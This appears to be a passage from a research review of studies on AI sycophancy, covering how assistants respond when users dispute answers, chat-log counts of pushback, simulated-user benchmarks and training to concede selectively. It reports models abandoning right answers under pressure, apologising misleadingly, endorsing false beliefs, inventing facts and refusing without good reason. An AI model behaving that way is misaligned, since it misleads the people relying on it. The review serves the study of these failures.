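Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to testing concessions, because some of their assistants had instructions about pushback. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. The "objective" version was told to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The most sycophantic version was told to move towards the user's view when the user pushed back. The other two were a mildly sycophantic version and a standard one with no such instructions.

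In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end in 82% of cases, the standard version in 60% and the most sycophantic version in 9%.

These large differences had only small effects on what people believed. In one study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week. They changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the standard one, but the differences between versions fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people used the assistant for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

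The policy questions had no correct answers, so it is unknown whether the people who lost confidence became more accurate. Participants could dispute what the assistant wrote but did not have to, and the researchers compared everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they argued. The study therefore measures the effect of having an assistant that would give way if challenged, more than the effect of the assistant actually giving way.

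Participants did react to the difference in manner, rating the objective version 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the standard version. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred the sycophantic assistant. But Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the standard one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's found extra sycophancy slightly less useful and less enjoyable. People seem to dislike an assistant that openly disagrees with them, but they don't seem to want more flattery than they already get.

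The objective version may also have lost points for its tone. The instructions changed both its tone and how readily it agreed, so it might have lost fewer points by disagreeing just as firmly but more warmly.

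## How often real users dispute an answer

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would object and when. Logs of ordinary conversations show how often people object when nobody has asked them to. Biswas and Lin studied 98,007 conversations in English from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to have collected.

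Users checked or challenged the assistant's answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). In the other replies, they carried on without visibly questioning the answer, although some may have looked it up elsewhere. A language model found these replies by reading each answer together with the user's next message.

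Biswas and Lin don't give the overall split between checks and challenges, even in their supplement, but they do report how often each kind of reply follows each other kind, which allows a rough estimate. If the mix of replies stays stable from one turn to the next, those rates imply about two checks for every three challenges, which would make about 11% of the replies checks and 17% challenges. The same calculation puts the two together at about 30%, close to the 28.7% that the researchers counted, so the estimate is probably not far off.

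The model's labels contain errors. One reviewer, who could not see them, agreed with 89% of the checks, 92% of the challenges and 81% of the acceptances. Acceptances are by far the largest group, so errors there matter most. The reviewer's disagreements imply that roughly one in seven of all replies was wrongly labelled as an acceptance. Some of those users were probably questioning the answer, which would put the true rate above 28.7%, but others may not have been responding to the assistant's claim.

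The count also leaves out every answer that got no reply. The user may have closed the window because they distrusted the answer or because they had what they needed. In the WildChat sample, users replied to an average of 3.3 answers per conversation. If each conversation ended with one more answer that nobody replied to, the count misses nearly a quarter of the answers in those conversations, as well as every conversation with only one answer. Visible disputes therefore probably follow fewer than 28.7% of all the answers people read.

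### A minority of very questioning conversations

Conversations vary widely around this average. Biswas and Lin looked at the 18,847 conversations that had at least five replies to checkable answers. In a tenth of these conversations, users checked or challenged the answer in at least 70.6% of those replies.

This group included 14.0% of the conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that opened with a search for information, and 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can tell at once that an answer was wrong when the code fails, whereas a draft letter is rarely simply right or wrong.

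Users were also more likely to challenge the assistant if their previous reply was a challenge (34.6% of the time) than if it was an acceptance (10.1%). Another 10.4% of replies after a challenge were checks. Most of the difference in challenge rates remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so it comes mainly from some conversations having many challenges throughout, and much less from one challenge setting off the next. It is unclear from the logs whether those conversations had a sceptical user, a hard problem or an assistant that kept failing.

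Not every challenge disputes a fact. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was about twice as high when the assistant had refused a request, and almost three times as high when the user had come for information. Many of the users who were refused presumably thought the assistant should have helped.

Users also had little evidence to inspect. Assistants invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Both figures are rough, because the method for detecting appeals to authority was often wrong and the saved conversations may lack sources that users saw on screen. Users checked and challenged answers with a link more often than answers without one, perhaps because assistants gave links mostly on subjects people were already inclined to ask questions about.

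### Why other counts differ

Other studies of real conversations report rates from 2% to almost 50%. Three of them cover very different samples:

- Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from April and May 2026.
- Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.
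- Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected about 11,000 conversations about health from WildChat and a similar public collection.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Conversations in which anything slowed the user down | 49.7% |
| Biswas and Lin | Replies to checkable answers that were checks or challenges | 28.7% |
| Anthropic | Conversations about relationships with any pushback | 21% |
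| Anthropic | Conversations about other personal matters with any pushback | 15% |
| Paruchuri and colleagues | Health conversations with disagreement or distress | 2.0% |

Biswas and Lin counted replies, while the others counted conversations. If users disputed one reply in ten at random, about 41% of conversations with five replies would contain a dispute. Counting by conversation should give higher rates, but most of the conversation rates are lower than Biswas and Lin's, so the definitions and the people must differ even more than the table suggests.

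The highest rate, from Shao and colleagues, uses the broadest definition. Their "friction" includes vague requests and misunderstandings as well as errors, so most of it is not pushback. They also sorted conversations by users' main response to Claude's output. Even for the kind of task where criticism was most common, only 18% of users mainly criticised the output and asked for specific changes. Users mainly rejected the output outright in 1% to 2% of conversations.

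In Anthropic's study, the rate depends on what counts as pushback. According to ThePrint, 38% of users added new details to steer Claude in another direction, while 15% openly pushed back on its analysis. Someone who writes "I should mention that he'd already apologised" may be disputing the advice or just completing the story. If the two groups don't overlap, counting both as pushback would raise the rate from 15% to 53%.

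A simpler explanation for the very low rate in health is that in 55% of those conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to disagree with the answer. Even if all the disagreement and distress occurred in the remaining conversations, the rate there would be only 4.4%. The rate also excludes requests for clarification.

Many people in the health conversations also put their own belief into the question, by asking whether a particular drug would work for their condition rather than which treatment was best. About a third of the conversations with a question about treatment included a leading question like this. Two doctors reviewed 75 of these questions, and both considered the proposed treatment inappropriate in 18. If the assistant goes along with such a proposal, the user has no reason to object, so a log can contain many mistaken beliefs and very little dispute.

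People may also question an answer less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-exchange conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude had produced something such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They may have trusted the polished result too much, or they may have tested programs by running them, which would not appear in the conversation.

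The people in these collections aren't a random sample of users. Someone who catches an assistant in a mistake may be more likely to share the conversation, which would help explain why ShareChat has a higher dispute rate than WildChat. People may also behave differently when they know others will read their messages. These counts perhaps support only the conclusion that open disputes today are common in some kinds of conversation and rare in most others.

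### Whether pushback signals an error

If users objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, an objection would be a useful warning to the assistant and its developer. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) looked for this pattern in WildChat conversations where a user stated an opinion or belief and the assistant clearly disagreed with it or endorsed it. One language model classified the assistant's replies, and another judged whether the user's next message pushed back.

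Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant disagreed with them and 8.2% when it endorsed their position. Both rates are below the 25.2% that Biswas and Lin found in the same collection, partly because Huang left out replies made in the middle of a dispute. The 20.5% applies only to clear disagreement. In a random sample of 50 disagreements, many of them presumably milder, 8% to 10% of users pushed back.

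About four in five users who met clear disagreement and stayed in the conversation did not dispute it. Some had no doubt changed their minds, and others may just have moved on. The count also leaves out a few objections, because the judging model was conservative and missed some short messages that only repeated a request.

Huang then had a language model judge whether the assistant had been right. The table also shows what happened when GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote the user's next message in the same conversations.

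| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagreed, and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position, and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's position, and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

When an assistant disagreed with them, real users pushed back almost as often if it was right as if it was wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 such replies are wrong. At these rates, users would push back on about 5 of the 20 wrong replies and 15 of the 80 right ones. The assistant would be wrong about 24% of the time when users objected and about 19% of the time when they replied without objecting.

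These figures would put *r* from the arithmetic at the start, the share of challenges in which the user is right, at roughly 0.24 for disputes of this kind. For these disputes to improve its accuracy, an assistant would have to accept right corrections more than three times as readily as wrong ones.

The estimate is uncertain. Huang had not planned to divide the results by correctness and presents the division as exploratory. The difference between 19.3% and 23.8% is small enough to be chance, so pushback might not be a sign of error at all. It might also be a considerably stronger sign than estimated. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged about 150 of the disagreements. By its judgments, real users pushed back in 14% of the cases where the assistant was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, an objection would raise the probability that the assistant was wrong from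 20% to just under a third.

The two judges agreed with each other only moderately, and their mistakes would tend to hide a real difference by mixing right and wrong replies together. As well as false statements, "wrong" often meant that the assistant had refused or objected without good reason. By the first judge's labels, most of the people who pushed back against disagreement were disputing a right reply, but by the second judge's labels, in a much smaller sample, about 17 people were disputing a wrong reply and 11 a right one.

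Users do not seem to push back less against better models. In WildChat, Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a later version of GPT-4o. If users mainly objected to errors, they should have objected less often to the stronger model. The comparison is only suggestive, because people may have asked the stronger model harder questions or become more demanding by the time it came out.

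### Errors that nobody disputes

When users don't push back on an answer, that is weak evidence that it is right. When the assistant wrongly endorsed the user's position, only 12.2% of the users who replied pushed back. They had little reason to object, since the error was their own belief. An assistant that corrects itself only when users object will therefore seldom correct the mistakes it shares with them.

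Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WallM*, found that many other errors go undisputed too. They ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and studied 96 people recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States. They assessed the chatbot's replies to 360 of the participants' messages and considered about 9% of the replies unacceptable, mostly because they were inaccurate or hid that their information was out of date.

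Users disputed just over a third of those bad replies. The researchers counted almost any sign of dissatisfaction as a dispute, including rephrasing the question or asking for another answer, so users must have said that something was wrong even less often. Inexperience doesn't explain much of this low rate, because most of the undisputed errors came well after people had started using the chatbot.

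But 9% of 360 is only about 32 replies, and a handful of very active people sent most of the messages. The study also doesn't report how often users showed dissatisfaction with good replies. If they did so about as often as with bad ones, their reactions couldn't be used to judge accuracy.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations in which users chose between replies from different models. Only 12 of the replies made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes.

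In the same sample, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. Another user asked whether Covid-19 vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. Both would count as pushback in a log, but the two users differed in how much they knew about the subject, which an assistant can rarely see.

### When a dispute appears to go well

Shao and colleagues also looked at how conversations turned out after something had gone wrong. A language model classed the outcome as productive if the difficulty led to clarification, refinement or learning. Outcomes were productive in 81.5% of the conversations where the user challenged Claude's reasoning and 76.8% of those where the user corrected a factual error, among the highest rates for any response users tried. The rate was 61.8% for the broader category of directly repairing the problem, which includes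 supplying missing material.

This is encouraging for people who hesitate to argue with an assistant, but it isn't evidence that arguing made users' beliefs more accurate. The classifying model had only the conversation, with no independent record of who was right. If a user wrongly "corrected" Claude and Claude politely agreed, the model could have classified the dispute as a successful clarification. Users who can say exactly what is wrong with an answer probably also know more, and might have reached a good outcome anyway.

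In Anthropic's own data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, which gives some reason to worry about such concessions. But the test for sycophancy included whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, so Claude had an additional way to fail when users pushed back. That may explain part of the gap, and the subjects on which people push back may explain another part.

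### Why simulated users can mislead a benchmark

Developers often test assistants with a language model playing the user, because this is cheaper than recruiting people. These tests are informative only if the simulated user objects in roughly the same situations as a real one. As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant was wrong to disagree as when it was right to, a far larger difference than among real users.

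The simulated user makes conceding look safer than it is. Suppose the assistant that is wrong in 20% of its disagreements concedes whenever a user objects. Out of 100 objections from real users, it would correct about 24 errors and abandon about 76 right answers, a net loss of 52 right answers. With the simulated user, it would correct about 37 errors and abandon about 63 right answers, a net loss of 26. The benchmark would therefore show only half the net loss that occurs with real users.

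The distortion is greater when the assistant endorses a false belief. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole because, seen from outside, the fall takes forever, while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the horizon. The real user then restated the argument. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system, which refuted the user's own position.

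An AI read 20 conversations in which the simulator had disputed the assistant's mistaken endorsement of a claim, and no person checked the AI's work. In 10 of them, the simulator had corrected the user's own claim, which no real user had done. A simulated user like this gives a sycophantic assistant another chance to correct itself, which real users seldom do. If the test scores the final answer, the assistant will seem more accurate than it is in practice.

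GPT-6 Luna also pushed back in 27.1% of cases both when the assistant had disagreed with the user and when it had agreed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because after a disagreement the simulator often replied that the assistant had misread the request. Huang counted those replies separately from pushback, but about half of a sample of them restated the user's position in other words. The finding about how the simulator responds to correctness is more robust, because it held when Huang counted all of those replies as pushback.

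GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, behaved in much the same way, with objections that depended on whether the assistant was correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement more like people do, but they objected far too often. Sonnet pushed back against 50% of disagreements, while real users in the same conversations pushed back against 21%. Both Claude models also objected more when the assistant was wrong. A benchmark's results can therefore depend on which model plays the user.

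The problem is smaller for tests that fix the user's position in advance, such as the 25-round disputes described earlier, because the user keeps objecting regardless of the facts. But these tests can't show how often people object in ordinary use, or how often their objections are right.

Huang tried two ways to make the simulator, GPT-6 Luna, push back more like real users. Showing it examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not teach it when to object. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed with the user, worked better when the assistant endorsed a false belief. Pushback in those cases fell from 57% to 41%. When the assistant wrongly disagreed, pushback barely changed, from 54% to 52%.

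## Assistant behaviour that lets good objections win

An exchange can reliably lead to the right answer only if the assistant changes its answer in response to good objections and keeps it in response to bad ones. Many tests of pushback check only the response to bad objections, because the scripted user is always wrong. Sinha (2026) tested both in *SycoBench-600*, using 600 multiple-choice items based on 272 questions in eight subject areas.

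In the benchmark, the user applies pressure in three ways: by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or suggesting a particular wrong option. In a further condition, the user suggests the right option. Sinha uses the responses to right and wrong suggestions to measure correction selectivity, which is much the same as the gap between *a* and *b* defined earlier.

A model that never changed an answer would fail this last condition. If it got 70 of 100 questions right at first, it would still have 70 right even after users gave it the answers to the other 30. A model that adopted every suggestion would accept all the corrections and all the mistakes. Both models have a selectivity of zero, because both treat right and wrong suggestions the same way.

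Sinha tested seven assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They differed substantially in how well they withstood pressure and how selectively they changed their answers. A model that would change its answer was not necessarily selective about when it did so. These models are well behind today's best, so the method is now more useful than their ranking.

### Ignoring users and ignoring evidence

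A test that only measured how well models resist objections would miss part of how newer models behave. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions, each with a statement that contradicted the model's answer. The model was right in half the cases, and the statement was right in the other half. They attributed the statement either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup result.

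| | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected nearly three quarters of the answers from trustworthy sources, including some that would have corrected its mistakes. A test that counted only how often models follow users would miss this and put Opus 5 far ahead. The table doesn't directly measure how well models accept right corrections and reject wrong ones, because each figure combines right and wrong statements. Opus 5 may also have been surer of its original answers, which would make it less likely to change them no matter who was speaking.

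To rule out that second explanation, Shapira and colleagues varied the instructions given to the same model. Prompts that warned against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to accept answers from trustworthy sources. The declines in sycophancy and in acceptance of those answers were closely correlated (0.87 among the four leading models tested).

Models may follow users partly because they treat any claim in the conversation as evidence, and not only to please them. When researchers told models that a private grader would see the answer and the user would not, the user's false claim influenced the models about as much as before. If so, an instruction to stop pleasing users could work by making the model less responsive to evidence in general.

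The kind of pushback also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on moral questions, comparing messages that stated the opposite opinion with messages that only disputed the model's answer. How easily a model gave way to one kind barely predicted how easily it gave way to the other (the average rank correlation across ten models was −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than after no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a mild "I don't think your answer is right". These moral questions had no agreed right answers, so the changes weren't necessarily errors. Still, a developer who tested only one kind of pushback could easily miss a weakness to the other.

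### What models write back

A user sees more than whether the answer changes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A scripted user then challenged each answer in one or more of six ways.

| What the user challenges | Example | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
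| Truth of the claim | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Its evidence or source | "That's baseless." | All |
| The assistant's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All |
| Its fit with established knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations and advice |
| The assistant's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

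Each challenge had mild, medium and strong versions. The mild version of the first was "I don't think that's quite right". A language model then labelled the 32,340 replies in four ways.

| Part of the reply | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The claim | Kept it (65.0%), softened it (18.4%), dropped it (15.1%) or replaced it with another (1.5%) |
| Whose authority counts | Kept authority with the assistant (75.0%) or passed it to an outside expert or the user |
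| Manner towards the user | Validated the user with an apology, praise or agreement (85.1%), stayed neutral (12.6%) or openly resisted (2.3%) |
| Support for the reply | Gave reasoning (55.9%), named a source (12.0%), or offered a bare assertion or a general appeal to authority |

The typical reply therefore sounded agreeable but kept the claim. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology. Apologies were more common after stronger challenges, appearing in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. An apology is a poor sign that the assistant has found a mistake, so a user who reads it as one may wrongly think the assistant has dropped its claim.

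Lee found an extreme case of the same pattern in OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. It opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

Models differed widely, and the differences did not follow size or general ability. GPT-5.2 dropped its original claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded authority to the user 26 percentage points more often than average. Responses also depended on the type of challenge, in ways that varied by model. When the user warned of harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held its claim 20 points more often than usual, while GPT-5.2 held its claim 25 points less often.

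None of this shows which models were selective. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so keeping the claim was nearly always correct there. Explanations and advice had no single right answer to score against. The finer labels are also uncertain, because two human annotators often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it.

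### Training models to give way selectively

An early attempt to train for both halves of the problem came from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Their method uses arguments between two small language models:

1. Both models answer a trivia question separately, so that they often disagree.
2. They discuss it for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies under different instructions, for example to persuade with logic or to resist persuasion. The discussion branches into a tree of possible conversations.
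3. Each reply gets a point if its answer is right, plus the points of every reply that follows from it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to right answers later.
4. The researchers pair alternative replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation. The one with more points becomes the preferred reply. In some pairs it holds a right answer, and in others it accepts a correction.
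5. Pairs that reward holding are more common, so the researchers discard some of them until the two kinds are balanced.
6. They train a model to imitate the preferred replies, and then to make them more probable than the rejected ones. This last step is called direct preference optimisation.

They also trained models on only one kind of pair. The table shows results on new trivia dialogues, half challenging a right answer and half correcting a wrong one.

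| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: kept a right answer | Llama 3.1 8B: accepted a correction | Llama 3.1 70B: kept a right answer | Llama 3.1 70B: accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Training only for resistance made the smaller model keep twice as many right answers, but it rejected most corrections and ended up less accurate overall. The larger model did badly on both counts, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training worked best for both models. If every right answer a model failed to keep counts as a concession, the larger model's correction selectivity rose from 16 points to 49.

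The balanced 70B model also stopped losing accuracy when a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Before training, that message cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%. After training, its accuracy stayed at 73%. On a test in which another model argued for misinformation, the balanced model adopted the false claim 23% of the time, down from 61% before training. The version trained only to resist did slightly better on that test, at 15%.

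Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could then predict 96% of a balanced model's decisions about whether to switch from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the rival answer. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. This is better than yielding to whoever insists, but a model that relies on plausibility can overlook evidence. If it gave Los Angeles a higher probability than Reno, for example, it could reject a correction from a user who had just checked a map.

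A different approach trains the model to answer as if the user had not expressed a view. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers took ordinary questions and wrote a second version of each in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They trained the model to respond to the second version as it had responded to the first. They used fresh responses from the same model because those from an older model could teach it outdated habits and weaker reasoning. They measured sycophancy by how often the model picked the user's suggested answer, and separately measured its accuracy on plain questions. A model could do well on both tests and still ignore users who were right.

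In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in four small open models, using four sets of questions. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, and when it was wrong, it received a note supporting the right answer. Before any extra training, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers, depending on the model, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones.

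Training against pressure alone often made models worse at using evidence. On fact-checking questions, it cut one Llama model's unsupported concessions by 33 points, but also cut its warranted corrections by about 50 points. Training on evidence alone often had the opposite effect. Training on both helped more. On questions about obscure people and works, the same Llama model's unsupported concessions fell by 47 points and its warranted corrections rose by 14. But training on both failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. It did worst on Qwen3-8B, which had been the most selective model before training.

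The test also made accepting evidence look safer than it is, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that accepted every note would have done very well. Fabricated citations, which led models to abandon the most right answers in SycEval, would be a harder test.

Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections may be hard to separate because they share parts of the model. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, and this also made the model less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues found a large overlap between the components behind the two behaviours.

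Lee tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity directly. In one small model, steering stopped all unwarranted concessions, which had affected 6.1% of right answers, but it also cut corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then applied steering only when the model's first answer seemed to be right. This would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but the gain was at most 0.4 points with the best available estimate. In this case, it was harder to tell when a concession was warranted than to control concessions.

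### What developers ask for in writing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. Under the February 2025 edition, the assistant was not supposed to say yes to everything "like a sycophant", and it could politely push back on requests that went against established principles or the user's own interests. That passage is about requests, though, and a user who disputes a fact may not be making one. An August 2026 update came closer to covering such disputes by clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

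In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Relying on judgment suits disputes about facts, because nobody can list all the good objections in advance.

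OpenAI tests whether its models follow the aims set out in the Model Spec, using prompts that researchers have reviewed for realism. It checks its scoring rules by applying them to sample replies that people have labelled as compliant or not.

Telling models not to change their answers without a reason has had mixed results. In Lee's test of one small model, the instruction had no measurable effect on either right or wrong answers. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a similar instruction helped a larger model keep right answers, but the simulated user was always wrong. Instructions can make some models less likely to change their answers, but Shapira and colleagues' results show that this doesn't make them better at telling good objections from bad ones.

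### Solving the problem again

An assistant can respond to an objection by reworking the problem before it considers the user's answer. Lee's experiments come close to this, because the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and named no alternative. Lee capped the models' next reply at either 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) or 1,024.

| Model and questions | Right answers dropped, short → long reply | Wrong answers corrected, short → long reply | Change in accuracy after the challenge, short → long reply |
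|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 points |

With more room to reason, the models corrected far more of their mistakes, and in two of the three cases they abandoned no more right answers than they did with less room. But they had first answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning itself, and the models might have gained as much by reasoning before they first answered.

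Huang and Zhang give better evidence that an objection can itself lead a model to usefully recheck its answer, because they compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the objection. In their arithmetic problems, the model had to work out whether a number would be above or below a threshold after many rounds of calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without an objection. For four of the six polite wordings of the objection, it showed them in 70% to 91% of replies, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the objection changed Sonnet's wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than its right ones.

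Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without recalculating. The same message changed its right answers about 16 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. Sonnet was also less likely to recalculate when the user claimed to be certain. It then showed calculations in only 43% of replies and more often just switched, although its changes still favoured correct answers.

Pressure can also distort the new reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested three models on image questions where they had given in to every kind of pressure tried. The researchers replaced the reasoning each model wrote under pressure with its own correct reasoning from before, and left the user's message in place. This recovered 40% to 67% of the correct answers the models had abandoned, depending on the kind of pressure. It worked well on maths problems but poorly on medical images. An assistant would probably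 recover fewer answers by itself, because the researchers used only reasoning they knew to be correct.

An assistant that solves the problem again without the user's answer may miss useful information in that answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model could sometimes recognise a right answer that it had failed to produce. The assistant may therefore do best to solve the problem first and then compare its result with the user's answer and reasons, although these experiments did not test that order.

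### Asking for the user's reason

A user who writes only "That's wrong" gives the assistant little to judge. Asking why could prompt the user to offer an argument or evidence, or reveal that they misread the question. The evidence for this is indirect because the model experiments varied the reasons users gave, not whether the assistant asked for them.

Those experiments suggest that good reasons help, but less than they should when they come from a user. Ma and colleagues gave models the same correct information either as a reference note or as something the user thought. Average correction rates were 7 to 15 points lower when the information was presented as the user's view. A person who explains the right answer in their own words may therefore succeed less often than one who pastes in the source.

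Asking for a reason also gives a mistaken user another chance to mislead the assistant. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed the result of a lookup tool especially often, and that most models followed a user who merely reported such a result nearly as often. An assistant that asks for evidence would still need to check it by opening the source or testing the argument.

### Saying what changed the answer

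An assistant that identifies the step or fact it got wrong gives the user something to check, which an apology alone does not. If the user was mistaken, checking gives them a chance to notice that the supposed correction doesn't hold up.

Huang and Zhang's results support asking a model to show its work on problems where the steps can be checked. For Sonnet 4.6, replies that showed new calculations were usually right. More than 98% of the replies that calculated from scratch had correct steps. Most errors came at the end, where a model stopped calculating and stated a final value. A user checking such a reply should therefore focus on whether the final value follows from the last written step.

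An assistant's stated reasons may also have little to do with whether it keeps or changes its answer. On the moral questions, Huang and Zhang gave models either a bare verdict or the same verdict with a rationale, presented as text the model had already written. The rationale made the verdict only about 3 points more resistant to an opposing opinion. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection.

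These results are about models, so they don't show whether people judge a concession better when the assistant explains it, which is what matters for the accuracy of their beliefs. An experiment could test this by giving people correct and mistaken concessions, with and without an explanation, and measuring how often they accept each.

### Holding an answer and showing a source

When an assistant believes it is right, it can keep its answer and show the user where to check it. The closest evidence from people comes from the story experiments described earlier, in which judges became much more accurate when an expert could show them genuine quotations. Those judges had no answer of their own to defend, so the benefit could be smaller in a real dispute.

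In Alnasser and colleagues' tests, assistants named a source in only 12% of their replies to a challenge. Grok 4.1 was an exception, with a rate 50 percentage points above the average. The models had no access to search or other tools, so they named sources from memory, and a reader would have had to find each source and check that it supported the claim.

Models also stuck to their claims slightly more often when users questioned the evidence than when users challenged them in other ways. For advice, the difference was 9 points. This would be reasonable if the models then gave good evidence, but a user who asks for a source and gets only a firmer restatement learns nothing new.

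### When a firm assistant is wrong

The main objection to firmness is that it can lead an assistant to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. A user who correctly disputes a wrong answer may give up when the assistant repeats it, as many people did in the adviser experiments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their training could make models more stubborn.

This risk grows as models get better at resisting pressure. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on the forces in structures such as bridges, a student submitted correct work but insisted it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Other leading models gave way more often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected correct work on about a quarter of the problems it had solved itself. The newest models did well, but a model that approved everything would also have passed this part of the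 test.

Defenders of firmness can reply that giving way is often worse. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, about 96% of first answers to the factual questions were right. If users challenged those answers at random, conceding would improve accuracy only if the assistant accepted right corrections more than 24 times as readily as wrong ones. Even the selective assistant from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right corrections and 10% of wrong ones, would end up about 6 points less accurate than one that never conceded.

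That argument depends heavily on the questions and on who objects. People don't challenge answers at random, and there is uncertain evidence from logs of real conversations that they are right more than 4% of the time. The assistant is also wrong more often on harder questions, so refusing to reconsider leaves more errors uncorrected. Qwen3-4B, for example, initially got only 66% of general knowledge questions right and became more accurate when it could reconsider.

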